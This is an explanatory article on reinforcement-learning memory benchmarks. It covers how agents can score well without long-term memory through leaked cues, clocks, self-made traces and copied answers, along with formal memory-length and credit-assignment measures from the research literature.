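# Reinforcement-learning memory benchmarks that can be solved without long-term memory

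## What a memory benchmark tests, and how it can be passed without remembering

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that collect reward. A memory benchmark is a set of tasks designed to test whether a trained agent can use information about an earlier event it can no longer observe. Researchers compare network designs on these benchmarks and often take a high score as a sign that a design remembers well. Audits have found that agents can pass some of these tasks without long-term memory, but have found no such shortcut in others.

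### Agents, observations and memory

An agent deals with its environment in discrete steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a short list of numbers, and chooses an action; the environment answers with a numerical reward and the next observation. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. The agent's aim is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, which Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write as

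G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The worked example below sets it to 1, so the return is a plain sum of rewards. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action, to increase the expected return. The policy is usually a neural network.

A task is partially observable if the current observation leaves out information that matters for acting well. In the card game Concentration, for example, the two cards now face up do not show where the earlier ones lay. That information is in the history, which consists of all observations and actions of the episode so far.

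Policies differ in how much of the history they can use. A memoryless, or reactive, policy uses only the current observation. A recurrent agent, commonly built with an LSTM or a GRU, keeps an internal state, which is a vector of numbers that it updates with each observation. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes memory this way, as a function that condenses the history into a memory state. A transformer agent instead attends to past steps held in its context.

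A policy's context length is the number of steps it can take directly as input. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) sets it at one for both memoryless and recurrent networks, because a recurrent network takes in one step at a time and has access to earlier steps only through its state. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) treats a recurrent policy's context as unlimited. The stricter definition is better for an audit because it separates what an agent can still read from what it has had to retain.

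### The benchmarks and the inference

Five benchmarks recur in the audits. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, 2016) introduced a first-person 3D game platform, built on the Quake III Arena engine, in which an agent sees only part of the world. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy et al., 2023) collects 15 small partially observable environments, from card games to mazes, where the agent receives short lists of numbers instead of images. *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch et al., 2023) offers three 2D environments in which an agent must, for example, memorise a list of movement commands and then carry them out in order. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) presents Memory Maze, in which an agent searches a randomly generated maze for coloured objects and has to return to the same objects many times. MiniGrid-Memory is a 2D grid task in which an agent sees a cue, walks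 down a long corridor and picks the exit that matches the cue.

When an agent scores well on a task that is supposed to need memory, readers tend to conclude that the agent remembers. Designers often say themselves that the task needs memory. Pleines and colleagues, for instance, state that their environments "cannot be mastered without memory". The conclusion follows if the task does need memory, but that is a strong claim. It means that no policy that ignores the past can score as well as the best policy that uses it.

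The evidence that a task requires memory is sometimes strong. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), agents that sensed only their own motion reached their goal in 95.1% of episodes in unfamiliar environments, while memoryless agents almost never did. For other tasks, there is little evidence beyond the designer's intention. Cherepanov and colleagues warn that an agent may seem to have long-term memory only because a task's set-up permits a shortcut.

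### A corridor with two doors

A simple task shows how the premise can hold and how easily it can fail. An agent starts at one end of a corridor and sees a coloured cue, red or green with equal probability. At the far end are two doors. After red, the upper door gives a reward of 1 and the lower door gives 0; after green, the rewards are swapped. The corridor is one tile wide, its cells all look alike, the cue is visible only from the starting cell, and the episode ends when the agent opens a door.

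At the doors a memoryless agent sees the same thing after red as after green. It must therefore choose the upper door with the same probability p in both cases, and its expected return is

½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½.

The expected reward does not depend on p, so training cannot raise it above 0.5 for a memoryless agent. An agent that remembers one bit until the end of the corridor earns 1. With R colours and R doors, the memoryless agent's expected reward falls to 1/R.

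The design goes back to the T-shaped mazes in which psychologists tested rodents. Onno Eberhard uses a red-or-green version to explain partial observability in AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025). *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) tested recurrent networks in corridors of 5 to 80 cells. In every run that met the paper's standard of success, the network carried at least log₂R bits through the corridor, the theoretical minimum (one bit for two colours, two bits for four). The strict form of the corridor therefore tests memory as intended, although Pasukonis and colleagues object that one bit is very little to remember.

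Now change one rule at a time and ask what an agent can earn if it retains nothing from the start of the episode.

| Version of the corridor | Retains nothing from the start | Remembers the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Colour visible only at the start | 0.5 | 1 |
| Colour also visible beside the doors | 1 | 1 |
| Corridor shorter than the agent's window | 1 | 1 |
| Second try allowed at a cost of 0.1; a tried door stays open | 0.95 | 1 |
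| Second try allowed at a cost of 0.1; a tried door looks untouched | 0.9 | 1 |

If the colour stays visible beside the doors, an agent can follow the rule "red, go up; green, go down" using only the current observation. Even a partial leak can inflate the score. If the colour shows at the doors in only 60% of episodes, a memoryless agent earns 1 in those and 0.5 in the rest, for an average of 0.8. Someone who expected an agent without memory to score at chance might well mistake that for fairly good memory.

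The corridor's length matters only in relation to the agent's window. If the cue and the doors are L moves apart, a window of L + 1 steps (counting the current one) still contains the cue when the agent reaches the doors, and the agent earns 1. With a shorter window, it earns 0.5 on average. An agent with a 25-step window therefore chooses correctly when L is 20 but guesses when L is 30. This agent isn't memoryless, but it uses only the part of the past that is still among its inputs. Cherepanov and colleagues call this short-term memory and reserve "long-term" for information from beyond the context length.

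When corridors vary in length, a fixed window may reach the cue in only some episodes. If the window needed is equally likely to be any whole number from 7 to 22 steps, a 14-step window is long enough in half of the episodes, and the average score is 0.75. In practice, windows tend to be short because the number of samples needed for learning generally grows exponentially with the window's length, according to Eberhard's AIhub article.

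The second try is a different kind of leak, because it makes the penalty for forgetting small without revealing anything about the cue. An agent that opens a door at random is right half the time and earns 1; otherwise it loses 0.1, opens the other door and earns 0.9. The average is 0.95, or 1 − c/2 for a penalty c. This assumes the tried door stays open, so the agent can see which one is left. If both doors look untouched after a failure, a memoryless agent that always prefers the same door gets stuck half the time, but one that chooses at random on every attempt makes, on average, one wrong attempt and earns 1 − c, or 0.9.

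The memory gap, the difference in return between agents with memory and memoryless agents on the same task, shrinks from 0.5 in the original corridor to 0.05 or 0.1. If the benchmark's score is the share of episodes solved instead of the return, the gap disappears. Real mazes are somewhat similar. Pleines and colleagues note that even a random agent might find the exit if it has enough time.

### Traces that the agent leaves for itself

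The colour beside the doors is the clearest example of an observable trace, which is something in the current or latest inputs that still carries information about an earlier event. The designer need not have put the trace there. An agent's own position or last action can also be one, and these are easier to overlook.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, built a corridor task like the example above, but with a wide corridor. A patch of grass at the start meant that the reward was on the left at the far end, and a patch of sand meant that it was on the right. The agent could see only one tile around its body. One of their agents, a convolutional network with no memory, still reached the correct end with probability 0.990 after grass and 0.977 after sand. When it saw the cue, it moved to the wall on the reward's side and followed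 that wall to the end, so its position at every later step indicated which way to turn.

The researchers then let the agent see the cue and start walking, but pushed it to the opposite wall before it reached the end. Its probability of success dropped to 0.107 when the cue was grass and 0.004 when it was sand. Since the cue had not changed, the drop is good evidence that the agent was using the wall it was near to tell which cue it had seen. In the two-door example, widening the corridor raises the memoryless agent's probability of success from 0.5 to almost 1, even though the cue is just as well hidden.

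Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that can occur only if some other particular observation occurred earlier. For example, a folded page corner shows that someone has had the book open. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be deleted from it without losing information about the next observation. An artifact must establish the earlier observation with certainty, but a shortcut can work with less. In the corridor, a trace that points to the correct door with probability 0.9 lets a memoryless agent earn 0.9 on average.

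Traces can also appear in the scenery. Pasukonis and colleagues observe that DeepMind Lab draws a skyline behind its mazes, and an agent can use the skyline to tell where it is without keeping track of its own movements.

### Clocks and fixed layouts

Some tasks that seem to require an agent to count steps can be solved without memory if the observation includes the time remaining. Pardo and colleagues describe a game with two states. In state A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave state B, where it receives a reward of -1 at every further step. In a ten-step episode, the best plan is to stay in A for nine steps and jump on the tenth. A memoryless agent that sees only its state cannot tell the tenth step from the first, so it does best to stay in A and earn nothing. If it also sees the time remaining, it can jump on the last step and earn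 1.

In the corridor with two doors, a clock can store the cue as well as replace counting. Suppose the observation includes the step number and waiting carries no penalty. The agent sets off at once if the cue is red and waits one step first if it is green. It then reaches the doors at step L + 1 after red and at step L + 2 after green, so it can choose the correct door from the step number and earn 1 without any internal state. The rules can prevent this, as they do in the Passive T-Maze of Ni and colleagues, where an agent that waits even once is penalized and runs out of time before it reaches the goal. For a similar reason, Morad and colleagues include among their baselines a network that has no memory but receives the current time step.

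Agents without memory can also use their own movements to track time. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019), agents saw two flashes and then had to wait for as long as the interval between them. A network without memory learned to do this, though less accurately than a recurrent one. It moved its gaze along a fixed path, so that where it was looking in effect told it how much time had passed.

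Knowledge that training has stored in the network's weights can also substitute for memory. If the upper door is rewarded in every episode, an agent that always goes up scores 1 without using the cue. If that door is rewarded in 80% of episodes, the agent averages 0.8. It is relying on past training rather than on anything it remembers from the current episode. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) tested agents in DeepMind Lab mazes whose walls and goal stayed the same from one episode to the next. In the small maze, a memoryless agent averaged 79 points and an LSTM agent 98. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the memoryless agent held a reactive policy in its weights or had learned to follow walls. They call it competitive, which fits the small maze better than the large one, where the scores were 81 and 153. POPGym and Memory Maze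 both use random layouts, so there is no fixed map to learn, though wall-following can still work.

### What a task allows and what an agent does

Each of these shortcuts means that some policy can solve the task without memory. A single memoryless agent with a high score is enough to show this. Showing that a task requires memory is harder, because a memoryless agent that scores badly may just have been trained badly, and a better one may exist.

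The task alone doesn't show whether a particular agent used memory. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a task in which an agent must find a hidden platform in a circular pool. The LSTM agent had memory and a reason to use it, but it appeared not to, and circled the pool at about the same radius each time. That judgement comes from looking at the agent's paths, so it is suggestive at best.

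Déletang and colleagues provide firmer evidence of the opposite case, in which an agent uses memory that the task does not require. They also trained an LSTM agent in their wide corridor. Like the memoryless agent, it walked along the wall on the side of the reward, and it could have relied on the wall in the same way. But when the researchers pushed it across the corridor, it still ended at the correct side with probability 0.996. Before the push, the two agents' success rates had differed by less than two percentage points.

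## How much history the rules of a task require

The rules of a task limit how much history an agent can need, and an auditor can often work out that limit without training anything. If two steps of history are enough for perfect play, a perfect score is no evidence of long-term memory. Ni and colleagues wrote exact definitions for this kind of analysis and applied them to about thirty tasks, most from earlier work.

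### Four memory lengths

Let h be the full history at some step, and let h[n] be the latest n observations and the actions between them. So h[1] is the current observation, and h[2] also contains the previous observation and the agent's last action.

The reward memory length of a task is the smallest n for which

E[r | h, a] = E[r | h[n], a]

at every step, for every history h and every action a. The left side is the average reward for taking action a after history h. The equation means that someone who knows only the latest n observations can predict the reward as well as someone who knows the whole episode. In the corridor with two doors, the reward for opening a door depends on the cue, so the reward memory length must reach back to the first step. For an agent that walks straight to the doors, that is L + 1 observations. But the definition covers every possible history, including those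 in which the agent dawdles. If the rules allow waiting, the reward memory length can therefore equal the horizon, the maximum number of steps in an episode.

The transition memory length applies the same test to the next observation, o′:

P(o′ | h, a) = P(o′ | h[n], a).

The required history can also be long in a corridor of identical cells, because whether the agent sees the doors next depends on how far it has walked.

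The other two lengths belong to a policy. The policy memory length is the smallest n for which

π(a | h) = π(a | h[n]),

where π(a | h) is the probability that the policy picks action a after history h. It can be much shorter than the context length. A transformer agent may have 1,000 past steps among its inputs and still base every action on the latest one.

Finally, the value memory length is the smallest n for which

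Q(h[n], a) = Q(h, a),

where Q(h, a) is the expected return from taking action a after history h and following the policy from then on. Here the latest n observations are enough to predict the whole return, where the first definition concerned only the next reward.

### From the task to the policy

An auditor mostly wants to know the policy memory length of the best policy. Computing it directly is hard, because one has to find that policy first. The reward and transition lengths are easier to read off the rules, and Theorem 1 of Ni and colleagues connects them to the policy:

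policy length ≤ value length ≤ max(reward length, transition length).

This holds for the optimal policy with the shortest memory. A task can have several optimal policies, and some use a longer history than necessary.

The proof has two steps. The first bounds the value length of any policy. An action's value consists of the reward it earns now plus all later rewards. To predict the current reward takes the reward length, and to predict the next observation takes the transition length. The later rewards also depend on what the policy does next. At the next step the policy looks back over its own memory length, but it counts from one step later, so it reaches one observation less far back from the present. This gives

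value length ≤ max(reward length, transition length, policy length − 1).

The second step shows that the optimal policy with the shortest memory never depends on more history than its value does. If it did, one could build a new policy that always picks the action with the highest value and uses only the shorter stretch of history on which the value depends. Ni and colleagues show that this new policy earns at least as much as the old one, so it would also be optimal. But it would have a shorter memory, which contradicts the assumption that the old policy had the shortest.

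Together, the two steps imply that the policy length is at most the largest of three numbers, one of which is the policy length minus one. The policy length is always greater than itself minus one, so it must be at most the larger of the other two numbers. The same limit also applies to the value length.

By Theorem 1, if both task lengths are short, some optimal policy needs only a short memory. If either length is long, the theorem doesn't determine how much memory the policy needs. In Delayed Catch, for example, the agent catches falling balls but receives its reward, the number of catches, only at the end of an episode of up to 280 steps. Predicting that reward requires the history of the whole episode, so the reward memory length is 280. But the best policy has a memory length of 1, because catches already made add the same amount to the return whatever the agent does next, so they don't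 affect which action is best.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, tested this case with trained agents (a POMDP is the formal model of a partially observable task). They delayed each reward by k steps in fully observable tasks. In one task, longer delays led to lower scores, but networks with memory did no better than a memoryless network. In a pole-balancing task, scores did not fall steadily as the delay grew. Delaying the reward makes learning harder, but the trained policy still doesn't need memory.

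### Repeat First and the copied answer

Repeat First, one of the POPGym tasks, looks like a plain test of long-term memory. As Morad and colleagues describe it, the agent receives one of four values at the first step, with a marker indicating that this is the value to remember. At each later step it receives a random value without the marker, and it earns a reward for naming the first value. In POPGym's documentation, the values are the suits of playing cards, and the agent has to name the first suit at every step. An episode lasts 51 steps with one deck and 831 steps with 16 decks, the largest version that Ni and colleagues consider.

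Whether an answer is correct depends on the first card, so the reward memory length is the full horizon, 831. But an agent can play perfectly by naming the suit shown when the marker is on and repeating its last answer otherwise. Each answer carries the suit forward, so the agent never has to look back to the first card. The last answer is in h[2], so the policy memory length is 2.

Copying works only until the agent makes a mistake. If it once says "clubs" when the first card was a heart, it will keep copying "clubs" until the end. Suppose the agent slips with probability 0.001 at each step and names one of the other three suits at random. Over 831 steps, an agent that remembers the first card is right 99.9% of the time, while a copying agent is right only about 70% of the time. In the shortest version, which has 51 steps, the copying agent is right about 97% of the time, so the weakness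 would be easy to miss. Such slips are normal in training, where agents take random actions to explore.

The figure of 2 therefore describes a policy that never errs. A policy that had to choose the best action after every possible history, including its own mistakes, would need the first card at every step, so its memory length would be the full horizon. If the agent also received its last reward, however, it could recover from a mistake without remembering the card. It would repeat an answer that earned a reward and otherwise try the next suit in a fixed order, finding the right suit after at most three wrong answers.

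The copying rule also requires that the agent receive its last action as an input. Morad and colleagues treat the previous action as part of the current observation, which lets even a memoryless policy solve Repeat First. But POPGym's documentation lists a separate wrapper that adds the last action to the observation, so the bare environment does not supply it. Without the last action, a memoryless agent sees only random suits after the first step and names the right one a quarter of the time.

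### How other tasks compare

Ni and colleagues' estimates for a selection of tasks show how far the two kinds of length can differ. The third column gives the larger of the reward and transition lengths. Where they could not give a number, "long" means long relative to the horizon.

| Task | Longest horizon | Length from the task's rules | Shortest optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyBullet, positions only | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
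| Delayed Catch | 280 | 280 | 1 |
| Repeat First | 831 | 831 | 2 |
| MiniGrid-Memory, 17 × 17 | 1,445 | 1,445 | at most 51 |
| Autoencode | 311 | 311 | 311 |
| Ballet | 1,024 | 1,024 | at least 464 |
| Mortar Mayhem | 135 | long | long |
| Memory Maze, 15 × 15 | 4,000 | long | long |

An optimal agent needs at most 3 × 17 = 51 steps in MiniGrid-Memory, enough to walk the horizontal corridor in both directions and then follow the vertical one. The reward length can reach 1,445 only because an agent could wander until time runs out. Fifty-one steps is still a lot of history, but a transformer agent with a 64-step context that took the shortest route would always have the cue in its input. Its success would then count as short-term memory in the sense of Cherepanov and colleagues, regardless of the nominal horizon.

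The PyBullet tasks, in which simulated bodies learn to move, hide either velocities or positions. If velocities are hidden, the agent can work them out from two successive positions. If positions are hidden, Ni and colleagues judge that the agent can approximate them from recent velocities, and call the memory length short.

They place POPGym's Stateless CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, in the same short-memory group because it hides velocities. But Morad and colleagues say that it hides positions, which the agent must work out by adding up velocities. POPGym's package page now lists a position-only CartPole, which fits the first description. The difference matters for an exact analysis. An agent that sees only velocities can infer the pole's angle fairly quickly, because gravity speeds up the fall by an amount that depends on the angle. The cart's position on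 the track has no such effect, so recovering it exactly requires adding up every velocity since the start.

Two other POPGym games fall in between. Ni and colleagues give upper bounds on the policy memory length of 144 steps for Battleship, the number of squares on the board, and 104 steps for Concentration, the number of cards in two decks.

Autoencode requires much more history. The agent watches a shuffled sequence of cards and then reproduces it. Copying the last answer doesn't help because the next card is different. Ni and colleagues say the agent reproduces the cards in reverse, while Morad and colleagues say it does so in order. With N cards, each answer in the original order refers to a card about N steps back. In reverse, the first answer refers to the latest card and the last answer to a card about 2N steps back. The reverse version therefore has a maximum look-back about twice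 as long, but both versions require remembering the whole sequence.

In Ballet, the agent stands among eight dancers, who perform one after another. Each dance lasts 16 steps, with pauses of 48 steps between them, so the show takes 8 × 16 + 7 × 48 = 464 steps. Only then can the agent walk to the dancer who performed a given routine. That may have been the first dancer, in which case the agent must remember the routine through the rest of the show, however fast it walks afterward.

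Memory Maze shows why Theorem 1 needs the transition length, because the task requires memory even though its reward memory length is 1. The agent earns a reward when it picks up the right ball, which depends only on the current observation and action. But what the agent will see around the next corner depends on a layout it may have explored thousands of steps earlier, and an optimal agent uses its knowledge of that layout to choose its route.

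### Storing information outside the network

In Repeat First, the agent can use its own earlier answers in place of long-term memory. Other tasks allow this only if the agent is free to record the cue in its actions. In TMaze Long, a corridor task, the agent can only move forward until it reaches the junction, so its past actions are the same after every cue. In Memory Length, the agent sees a cue at the start and has to answer at the end, up to 100 steps later. Ni and colleagues give its policy memory length as the full horizon. If the actions in between carry no reward, however, a policy memory length of 2 is enough there too, because the agent can name the cue at once and repeat itself until the end, a strategy that an estimate made by hand can easily miss.

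In *The Act of Remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) gave agents an external memory and extra actions for writing to it. At each step, the agent's memoryless policy receives the current observation and the memory's contents, then chooses one action for the environment and one for the memory.

Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which an agent has to reach a cookie. An invisible force pulls the agent down, so when it tries to move up, it moves down 90% of the time. A button switches the force off. The agent cannot see whether the force is on, so no memoryless policy is optimal in the original task. With one writable bit of external memory, the agent can press the button, record that it has done so, and head for the cookie. They prove that, under some assumptions, a memoryless policy with a sufficiently large external memory can match the best policy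 that uses the full history.

An ordinary environment can provide such a bit by accident. In Déletang and colleagues' wide corridor, the agent stored the cue by walking to one wall. The reward still depended on the distant cue, but a policy with a memory length of 1 could earn it.

Training may not find such a policy. In the cookie task, two standard learning algorithms failed to use the single bit reliably, partly because the agent can record something false. If it records that the force is off before it has pressed the button, the situation looks better than it is.

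A still simpler task shows how this misleads a learner. The agent must take actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order to earn a reward of 1. Every state looks the same, and the external memory holds the last action the agent saved. Starting with action 1 is worth γ², since the reward comes two steps later. Starting with action 2 is worth nothing, but it leaves "2" in the memory, and in the agent's experience, taking action 3 with "2" in memory earns 1. An algorithm that estimates each value from the next situation will therefore value starting with action 2 at γ, which is more than γ². In the experiment, the learner kept switching between the optimal policy and one that earned nothing.

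Toro Icarte and colleagues tested an agent whose memory could store only real observations, up to three at a time, and let the agent choose which to keep. On a 7 × 7 MiniGrid-Memory task, with the agent's view narrowed to 3 × 3 cells, every run reached a good policy, while about half of the LSTM runs ended with poor ones. A low score from one type of agent is therefore weak evidence of how much history the task's rules require.

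### Windows and fading traces

A memory length counts how far back the needed information lies. It is natural to read it as the size of the window an agent needs, but an agent can also carry a summary forward. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, compared windows with one simple summary, the memory trace. The trace z is a running average that the agent updates with each observation y:

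zₜ = λzₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)yₜ.

The forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the trace contains only the current observation, and larger values make older observations fade more slowly. An observation from k steps ago has a weight of (1 − λ)λᵏ.

An observation is lost completely once it drops out of a window, but a trace can preserve the whole history. Eberhard and colleagues prove that if λ is a fraction between 0 and 1, and no observation vector is a weighted sum of the others, any two different finite histories leave different traces. However, those traces can be hard to tell apart. After a corridor of 100 steps, the cue has a weight of about 0.0037 if λ = 0.99, but only about 4 × 10⁻³¹ if λ = 0.5, which is too small for any network to read in practice.

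Traces can make learning easier than windows do. With four possible observations, there are 1,048,576 different windows of ten steps, and an agent that treats each as a separate case has to learn about all of them. For a T-maze with a corridor of length k, Eberhard and colleagues show that the complexity of learning grows at least as fast as 4ᵏ with windows, but no faster than k³ with traces. They measure complexity by the size of the set of functions the learner must choose from. This size gives an upper bound on the error for a given amount of data, so the result doesn't prove that every learner with a window will do badly. When λ is below ½, their theory shows no advantage for traces.

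In a MiniGrid version of the maze, with 50 training runs per setting, one kind of agent had a window as long as the corridor, and the other had the current observation and one slow trace. The agents with traces succeeded more often in long corridors. A long memory length therefore makes a task demanding for an agent with a window, but it is a much weaker sign of difficulty for an agent that can carry the cue forward in a small state.

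### Weak points of the method

Ni and colleagues estimated all their lengths by hand from the task descriptions, and they list the lack of a program to do this as a limitation. Most tasks have too many possible histories to check them all. With four observations and four actions, each step can go 16 ways, so a 51-step episode has 16⁵¹ possible histories, or more than 10⁶¹. The disagreements over Autoencode and CartPole show how much the estimates depend on getting the rules right.

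The estimates also concern exactly optimal policies. In the corridor where a second try reduces the reward by 0.1, the best policy has to remember the cue, yet a memoryless agent can earn 0.95 out of 1. The corridor's long memory length is correct, but it doesn't show how little reward memory adds. Similarly, Ni and colleagues point out that an agent in Memory Maze can always find the next ball by searching the whole maze. This is slow but earns some reward.

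Requiring exactness also causes a problem when observations are noisy. Eberhard and colleagues discuss a hidden state that is either 0 or 1, changes with probability p at each step, and produces a wrong observation with probability q. The exact probability that the state is now 1 depends on every observation so far. If the agent's reward depended on the state, the reward memory length would be the full history. Yet with p = 0.1, the correlation between the current state and the state 50 steps ago is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.00001. Memory length therefore doesn't distinguish observations that barely matter from those that decide the outcome.

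Memory length also doesn't measure how much the agent has to store, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that remembers the first card in Repeat First holds two bits for the whole episode. In Autoencode, the order of the suits alone in a single 52-card deck amounts to about 95 bits. The two tasks would require very different amounts of storage even if their memory lengths were equal.

### Later measures of memory demand

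Wang and colleagues replace the single length with a set of past steps, which they call the memory demand structure. The observations and actions at these steps predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. In the POPGym task Repeat Previous, the agent may have to name the value it saw four steps ago. A window would need five observations, but the reward depends only on the current step, when the agent answers, and the one four steps earlier.

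Wang and colleagues also measure how much each moment contributes. Their memory complexity polynomial has a term xᵏ for the moment k steps back, and its coefficient is how many bits of information that moment provides about the next observation and reward. This amount can depend on the order in which the moments are considered, so they average over all orders. Suppose an outcome is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins shows tails and 0 otherwise. Either coin alone gives no information about the outcome, but the two together determine it, so averaging over both orders credits each coin with half a bit. Wang and colleagues say that the calculation requires so much computation that it is largely limited to artificial tasks.

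Researchers have built tasks to match chosen memory demands. In one family, each observation is a number between 0 and 1, and the next is the fractional part of the sum of the last k numbers. The agent has to predict which of eight equal intervals the next number will fall in. Scores fell as k rose, for various memory designs and under two training algorithms. Because the rule uses a known number of past observations, this is clearer evidence about memory than a result from a maze in which several things change at once.

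Even here, the number of past moments needed for one prediction can understate how much the agent must remember. Once the sequence is under way, the next number also equals twice the current number minus the one k steps back, again keeping only the fractional part. A single prediction therefore needs only two numbers, however large k is. But the agent has to predict at every step and will need each of the intervening numbers in turn, so it must store them all. Likewise, in Repeat Previous, an agent that looks four steps back has to store four values at a time, or eight bits.

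The demand structure describes predictions of observations and rewards, so its relation to the policy is one-way, as in Theorem 1. A distant moment can appear in the structure even when an optimal policy needs no memory, as in the delayed-reward tasks of Wang and colleagues.

How far back an agent must remember does not show whether it must also discard old information. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) chain T-mazes together so that each corridor begins with a new cue, which replaces the old one. The agent never needs to remember anything from before the current corridor. A single T-maze with a corridor of the same length requires equally old information, but an agent that only holds on to the first cue will succeed there and fail in the chain. In their experiments, recurrent agents were better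 at replacing old cues than transformer agents, which often failed on anything beyond simple retention.

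## Telling memory apart from credit assignment

An agent with a good memory can still fail a memory task. Suppose the cue in the corridor with two doors lies one step behind the starting cell, so the agent sees it only if it turns around. An agent that never learns that turning around helps it get the reward will have to guess which door to choose, however well it could have remembered the colour. Working out which earlier actions led to a later reward is a separate problem, which researchers call credit assignment.

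An audit that compares agents with and without memory can miss a task's need for memory. If neither agent looks at the cue, both average 0.5 and the gap between them is zero, even though the task requires memory. Ni and colleagues therefore defined a credit-assignment length, measured in steps forward from a decision, alongside their memory lengths, which are measured in steps back.

### How long a good action takes to pay off

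Let Gₙ(h, a) be the expected discounted sum of the next n rewards if the agent takes action a after history h and then follows its policy π. For n = 1 this is the immediate reward. If n covers the rest of the episode, it is the full expected return Q(h, a). An action is greedy if no other action has a higher Q. The credit-assignment length of a history is

c(h; π) = min { n : Gₙ(h, a\*) > Gₙ(h, a′) for some greedy a\* and every non-greedy a′ }.

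It is the smallest number of steps, counting the present one, after which a best action has earned strictly more than every action that is not among the best. The length of a policy is its worst case, and the length of a task is the smallest value that any optimal policy achieves:

c(π) = max c(h; π) over all histories h that π can reach,

c(task) = min c(π\*) over all optimal policies π\*.

The minimum matters because optimal policies can differ in how soon a good action leads to higher reward. In an example by Ni and colleagues, two optimal policies differ only in a later choice between equally good actions, yet their credit assignment lengths are 2 and 3.

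In a five-step task with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent takes a key or leaves it at step 1. Nothing happens in steps 2 to 4. At step 5 the agent can open a door, which gives a reward of 1 if it has the key and 0 if it does not. Over the first four steps or fewer, both choices at step 1 return 0. Over all five, taking the key returns 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and leaving it returns 0, so the credit assignment length at step 1 is 5. At step 5 it is 1, because the door's reward is immediate. The worst case is 5, and since every optimal policy takes the key, the task's credit assignment length is also 5. An immediate reward of 0.1 for taking the key would reduce it to 1.

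Ni and colleagues connect this length to temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating values. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the current situation toward the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. Each update therefore carries the effect of a reward back by one step. If the agent updates its estimates in the order it visits the situations, it needs five successful episodes in the key task before its estimate for taking the key rises above zero.

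The length leaves out some of what makes credit assignment hard. Ni and colleagues note that it ignores random variation in intermediate rewards, which can hide the effect of an early action. It also measures only how soon the best action's total reward first exceeds that of the alternatives. An action that brings a small reward at once, a larger loss at the next step and a large reward only at the end can therefore have a length of 1.

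### Moving the cue by one step

Ni and colleagues built two T-shaped mazes that differ mainly in where the cue is. They took the terms "passive" and "active" from *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018).

In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts at the left end of a corridor of length L, in the cell that shows which of two goals is correct. It can move left, right, up or down. The episode lasts T = L + 1 steps, just enough for L moves to the junction and one move into a goal. At each of the first T − 1 steps, the reward is 0 if the agent is as far along as it would be after walking straight, and −1/(T − 1) if it has fallen behind. At the last step, the reward is 1 for the correct goal and 0 for the other.

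With T = 5, the penalty is 0.25. An agent that walks straight and turns correctly gets a return of 1. An agent that stands still at the first step stays one cell behind, is penalized four times and reaches the junction only as time runs out, so its return is −1. A memoryless agent can learn to walk straight but has to guess at the junction, so its best average return is 0.5.

The agent immediately loses reward for any wrong move in the corridor or wrong turn at the end, so the credit-assignment length is 1. The memory length is T because the final reward depends on the first observation.

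In the Active T-Maze, the cue cell is one step to the left of the start. The best plan is to step left, walk T − 2 steps right to the junction and turn. The first step earns 0 whatever the agent does, and later steps are penalized only if the agent is behind where it would be had it visited the cue cell first. With T = 5, an agent that visits the cue cell and an agent that heads straight for the junction both earn 0 for four steps. At the fifth step, the first agent earns 1 if it uses the cue, while the second earns 0.5 on average. The advantage of visiting the cue cell appears only at the last step, so the credit-assignment length and the memory length are both T. The best memoryless score is still 0.5.

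The advantage also depends on what the agent does with the cue. If the agent still guesses at the junction, looking at the cue also earns 0.5, so the agent gains nothing yet from the detour. But an agent that never takes the detour gets no practice at remembering the cue. In training, memory and credit assignment therefore depend on each other, even though they are defined separately.

A cue that is visible from the start does not guarantee a short credit-assignment length. Ni and colleagues note that Bram Bakker's 2001 T-maze resembles their passive maze but has no penalty for moving left, which brings its credit-assignment length close to T. The corridor with two doors has the same weakness. Discounting later rewards makes walking better than waiting, but the difference in reward appears only when a door opens.

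### Long credit assignment with little to remember

Key-to-Door, another task from Hung and colleagues, makes the opposite demands from the passive maze. In the first phase the agent can pick up a key, in the second it collects apples for immediate reward, and in the third it reaches a door that opens only if the agent has the key. The best action at the door is to try to open it, whether or not the agent remembers the key, so the policy needs little memory. But the reward for picking up the key comes only at the end.

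Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, with a reward of 5 for opening the door. Their baseline agent learned to collect the apples but did not consistently pick up the key. They then added a component that learns which earlier events predict a later reward and gives the agent extra reward when those events occur. With it, the agent picked up the key, opened the door and still collected all the apples. This is good evidence that the baseline agent's problem was credit assignment.

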